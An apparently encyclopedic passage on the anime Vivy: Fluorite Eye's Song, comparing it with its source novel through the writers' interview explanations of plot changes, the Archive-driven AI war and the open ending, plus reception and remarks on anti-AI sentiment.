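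Morrissy's best example is a scene with Kakitani, a young member of the anti-AI group Toak who is trying to kill the politician Aikawa. In the novel, he drives a trailer at Aikawa, who has almost escaped, and Vivy blocks it with her body. She came to protect Aikawa, so she has nothing to decide. In episode 2 of the anime, Vivy instead shields Kakitani from falling debris. She says she did it for her mission, which exasperates Matsumoto.

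As Asimov worded it, the first law also forbids a robot to let a human come to harm by doing nothing, so a robot that followed it would hardly need another reason to rescue someone. Without that law, the rescue seems to depend on how Vivy understands her instruction to make everyone happy, since "everyone" has to include a man who hates AIs. The change replaces a standard rule for robots with a motive particular to Vivy, and it gives her and Matsumoto something to quarrel about.

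It also makes her look less capable at the start, as do some smaller changes. She is already a popular performer in the novel, whereas in the anime hardly anyone comes to hear her. The anime adds a bomb scare at NiaLand before she takes Matsumoto's warnings seriously. Morrissy thinks these changes emphasize how far she has to develop, both as a singer and as Matsumoto's partner. In both versions, Matsumoto reminds her at the plane crash that she must serve humankind rather than individuals. The anime therefore keeps the idea behind the Zeroth Law, but presents it as Matsumoto's argument.

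When Matsumoto mocks Vivy's stiffness on stage in episode 1, she replies that she is smiling, and then her heels click faster as she walks away. Umehara took this as anger that she doesn't recognize in herself. Ezaki added the faster footsteps to the storyboards; they weren't in the script. Atsumi Tanezaki, who voices Vivy, put a little more emotion into her performance with each episode.

### Why Vivy trusts Estella

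Estella is the AI in charge of the space hotel Sunrise, and in the original history people blame her for crashing it. Much of the first volume concerns the earlier death of the hotel's owner, Ash Corvick. Some people suspect Estella of killing him, while others suspect his sickly brother Arnold, who inherited the hotel despite having no talent for business. Arnold and Estella have believed for years that Ash killed himself, but his death turns out to have been an accident. Ash had wanted Estella to become a singer but died before he could tell her, so she starts singing only because of what happens in the story.

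There was no time in the anime to solve this mystery, so the writers reduced the investigation to a passing mention of the accident. They also made Estella the owner and had her sing regularly to the guests. At the end of episode 3, Vivy hears her sing and is certain that Estella had nothing to do with Ash's death.

Umehara said they were apprehensive at first because they weren't sure an AI in *Vivy* should make such an illogical and emotional decision. They settled the matter by tying the decision to Vivy's mission. She cares more than anything about singing with all her heart, so she can hear whether another AI sings that way. Nagatsuki recalled that while he was writing the script, this scene convinced him he could build on the novel in that direction. The solution is economical, but viewers have to accept a voice as proof of innocence, which readers of the novel never had to do.

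In episode 4, Estella and Elizabeth, a sister AI whom Toak had used for the attack, stay aboard the falling hotel to break it up so that it burns in the atmosphere. Vivy responds, "I think I am jealous." Umehara wrote the line and says it came to him without much thought. Nagatsuki believes it keeps the scene from seeming merely sad, because viewers learn from it that an AI would envy Estella for completing her mission, even though doing so ends her existence.

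### Why Saeki dies

In the original history, the researcher Tatsuya Saeki married his AI nurse, Grace. Vivy and Matsumoto's changes to history prevent the wedding. Grace instead becomes the central computer of Metal Float, and Vivy has to destroy her to shut the island down.

In the novel, Saeki lives a long life. He meets Diva 37 years later and tells her that he was angry at first but understands why Vivy did it. In the anime, he meets Vivy soon afterwards, in the church where he and Grace would have married. He tells her that her song reminds him of Grace, then shoots himself in front of her.

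The writers didn't originally intend him to die, but they needed something to cause the events of episode 7, in which Vivy has become Diva, a cheerful star with no memory of her work with Matsumoto. In the novel, Vivy and Diva are separate personalities much earlier, and Vivy sleeps between the Singularity Points while Diva goes on performing. In the anime she is one person until the end of episode 6, so the writers had to invent a shock strong enough to divide her.

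Saeki's death can have this effect because the mission now matters so much. His death makes Vivy realize for the first time that her singing might not make people happy, and the anime has given her no other rule to follow.

Many viewers blamed Nagatsuki for the suicide. He pointed out that Umehara had written the scripts for both episodes, and Umehara replied that the idea had been Nagatsuki's. In script meetings, the writers and staff disagreed over whether to show the gun Saeki was holding behind his back. If viewers could see it, they would wonder whether he meant to shoot Vivy, himself or nobody, but the suspense might distract them from the conversation. The writers and staff kept it hidden because viewers had already seen him with the gun during the battle.

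The anime leaves out the gentle chapter that follows Grace's destruction in the novel. Diva discovers that another personality sometimes controls her body, treats it as a bug, and worries about it so much that she freezes on stage. A shopkeeper tells her that his father's obsession with her ruined his life. Then a human idol who might have been her rival turns out to be a fan, and Vivy leaves her a message telling her to stop worrying and sing as usual. Morrissy found this ending "sweet and mellow", in complete contrast to the anime's.

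### Diva's disappearance and Vivy's song

Nagatsuki and Umehara knew that Diva would vanish at the end of episode 9, so they tried to make her charming enough for viewers to miss her. Umehara expected people to want Vivy back at first. To give Diva more time, they cut much of the novel's story about Ophelia and her partner AI, Antonio, although Nagatsuki was fond of it. He recommended the book to anyone who wanted the rest, and said it was darker and about jealousy between AIs.

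Vivy comes back without Diva and can no longer sing. When the writers started on episode 10, they had decided only that she would compose a song. The story was meant to span 100 years and had covered 60, so they also needed to show many years passing. They introduced Osamu Matsumoto, the scientist who will create the AI Matsumoto, as a boy who visits Vivy once a year. He grows up while she struggles with the song. At their last meeting she touches a baby. AIs cannot leave children behind, and what she feels lets her begin composing.

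### How a song ends the war

The writers had always meant Vivy to stop the war by singing, but Nagatsuki didn't think a modern audience would accept an ending in which people simply heard a beautiful song and put down their weapons. The AIs were attacking too, and there was no obvious reason a song would affect them. The writers therefore made the song carry a program that acts on the AIs, while humans respond to its emotion.

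That raised the question of who had written the program. People at the meetings suggested various characters, but Nagatsuki said it had to be someone the audience had been aware of throughout, and they narrowed the choice to Archive. Archive is the network database that connects the AIs, and the last episodes reveal that it caused the war. Vivy first meets Matsumoto there, in episode 1. Archive sees her composing as a creative ability that AIs normally lack, decides that she is special and entrusts her with the future of the world. Without her song, Archive would have had no reason to choose her, so episode 10 matters to the plot as well as to Vivy's development.

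This explains how a song could stop machines, but the ending now relies on Archive being willing to give its opponent a chance. Umehara said the writers had planted many hints in episodes 11 and 12. The staff also knew what Archive was by the time the actors recorded episode 1. In *Vivy*'s *Cast Interview Vol.9* (2021), Sayaka Ohara, who voices Archive, says she had assumed she was playing a sort of narrator until the staff told her that Archive was the "final boss". She kept her voice flat and neutral to avoid giving this away. Viewers learn Archive's intentions in episode 12, where it refers to itself as both "I" and "we". Ohara recorded both voices in one take to keep up the momentum.

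Umehara had trouble finding a strong scene to put before the song in the last episode. Nagatsuki suggested a conversation with Navi, Vivy's first support AI, who had faded from the story after Matsumoto arrived. Navi tries to stop Vivy by showing her a hologram of Momoka, to whom Vivy had promised that she would one day sing on NiaLand's main stage. Momoka's return pleased Ezaki, who was fond of her and had kept asking whether she really had to die in episode 2.

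### Why Vivy can't start again

Vivy herself travels back in time in episode 12, but only to a point shortly before the final battle. Somebody at the script meetings asked why she didn't go back further. If she could return to the beginning and try again, as Subaru does with Return by Death, defeat would be much less serious for her.

Nagatsuki gave Mipon two reasons. The first, a technical one, was that the original journey moved only Matsumoto's data and information about the future, while this one also had to carry all of Vivy's data. By then the Archive satellite had fallen, so she had no means of going further. Umehara added that they had to consider energy capacity, and that Dr Matsumoto briefly mentions a limit in the episode.

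The other reason is that Archive could have gone back 100 years as well, taking its own experience with it. Events might then have unfolded so differently that Vivy's knowledge was useless, and Nagatsuki thought Archive would probably have won. The shorter jump keeps the two sides fairly equal. (The producer also proposed, as a joke, that Vivy should team up with all her sister AIs and beat up the villains.)

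Nagatsuki and Umehara deliberately left the final scene open. A short-haired Vivy talks to Matsumoto, but the writers don't explain how much time has passed or what she remembers, and they have different answers themselves.

### Reception and a possible sequel

Nagatsuki said that episode 6 caused the most discussion of any in the series. He and Umehara both read foreign viewers' comments, and Umehara had the impression that people debated the ending more on overseas websites than on Japanese ones.

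Morrissy doesn't consider *Vivy* revolutionary, and finds its sentimental drama stronger than its use of familiar science-fiction ideas. But Morrissy thinks it deserves to be remembered as a successful original anime, and couldn't say whether the novel or the anime told the story better. That comparison goes only as far as the second volume, so it doesn't cover the novel's version of the ending. In October 2026, the British distributor Anime Limited announced a collector's edition of the series for 2027.

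Nagatsuki ruled out a second season in the Mipon interview, as Morrissy reported in *Vivy Writers Explain Why the Anime Won't Get a Second Season*. He and Umehara thought the story had "wrapped up quite nicely". He said this wouldn't have changed even if the show had been a smash hit.

He was more open to side stories. He suggested an audio drama or a video release if there was enough demand, perhaps about Vivy's secret sisters or about Singularity Points that the series hadn't shown. The day before, he and Umehara had discussed a version in which Vivy fails her mission. They had already written one audio drama for the first Blu-ray and DVD sets, which came out on 30 June 2021, to cover background that didn't fit in the episodes. Wit and Aniplex don't appear to have announced any sequel or spin-off since then.

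### Nagatsuki's remarks on real AI

Mipon also asked whether a group like Toak might one day exist. Nagatsuki said it was possible. He said AIs were very convenient and were becoming part of all kinds of things, and he was "fairly certain" that similar groups would form out of anger at AI taking people's work.

He said this in 2021, before ChatGPT made AI writing tools familiar to the public. He was answering a question about a fictional terrorist group, and he predicted how other people would feel without saying whether he would sympathize with the group himself. He doesn't seem to have spoken publicly since about generative AI or its effect on novelists, so his views on either are unknown. The plot of *Vivy* doesn't establish them, especially since he shared the writing with Umehara.
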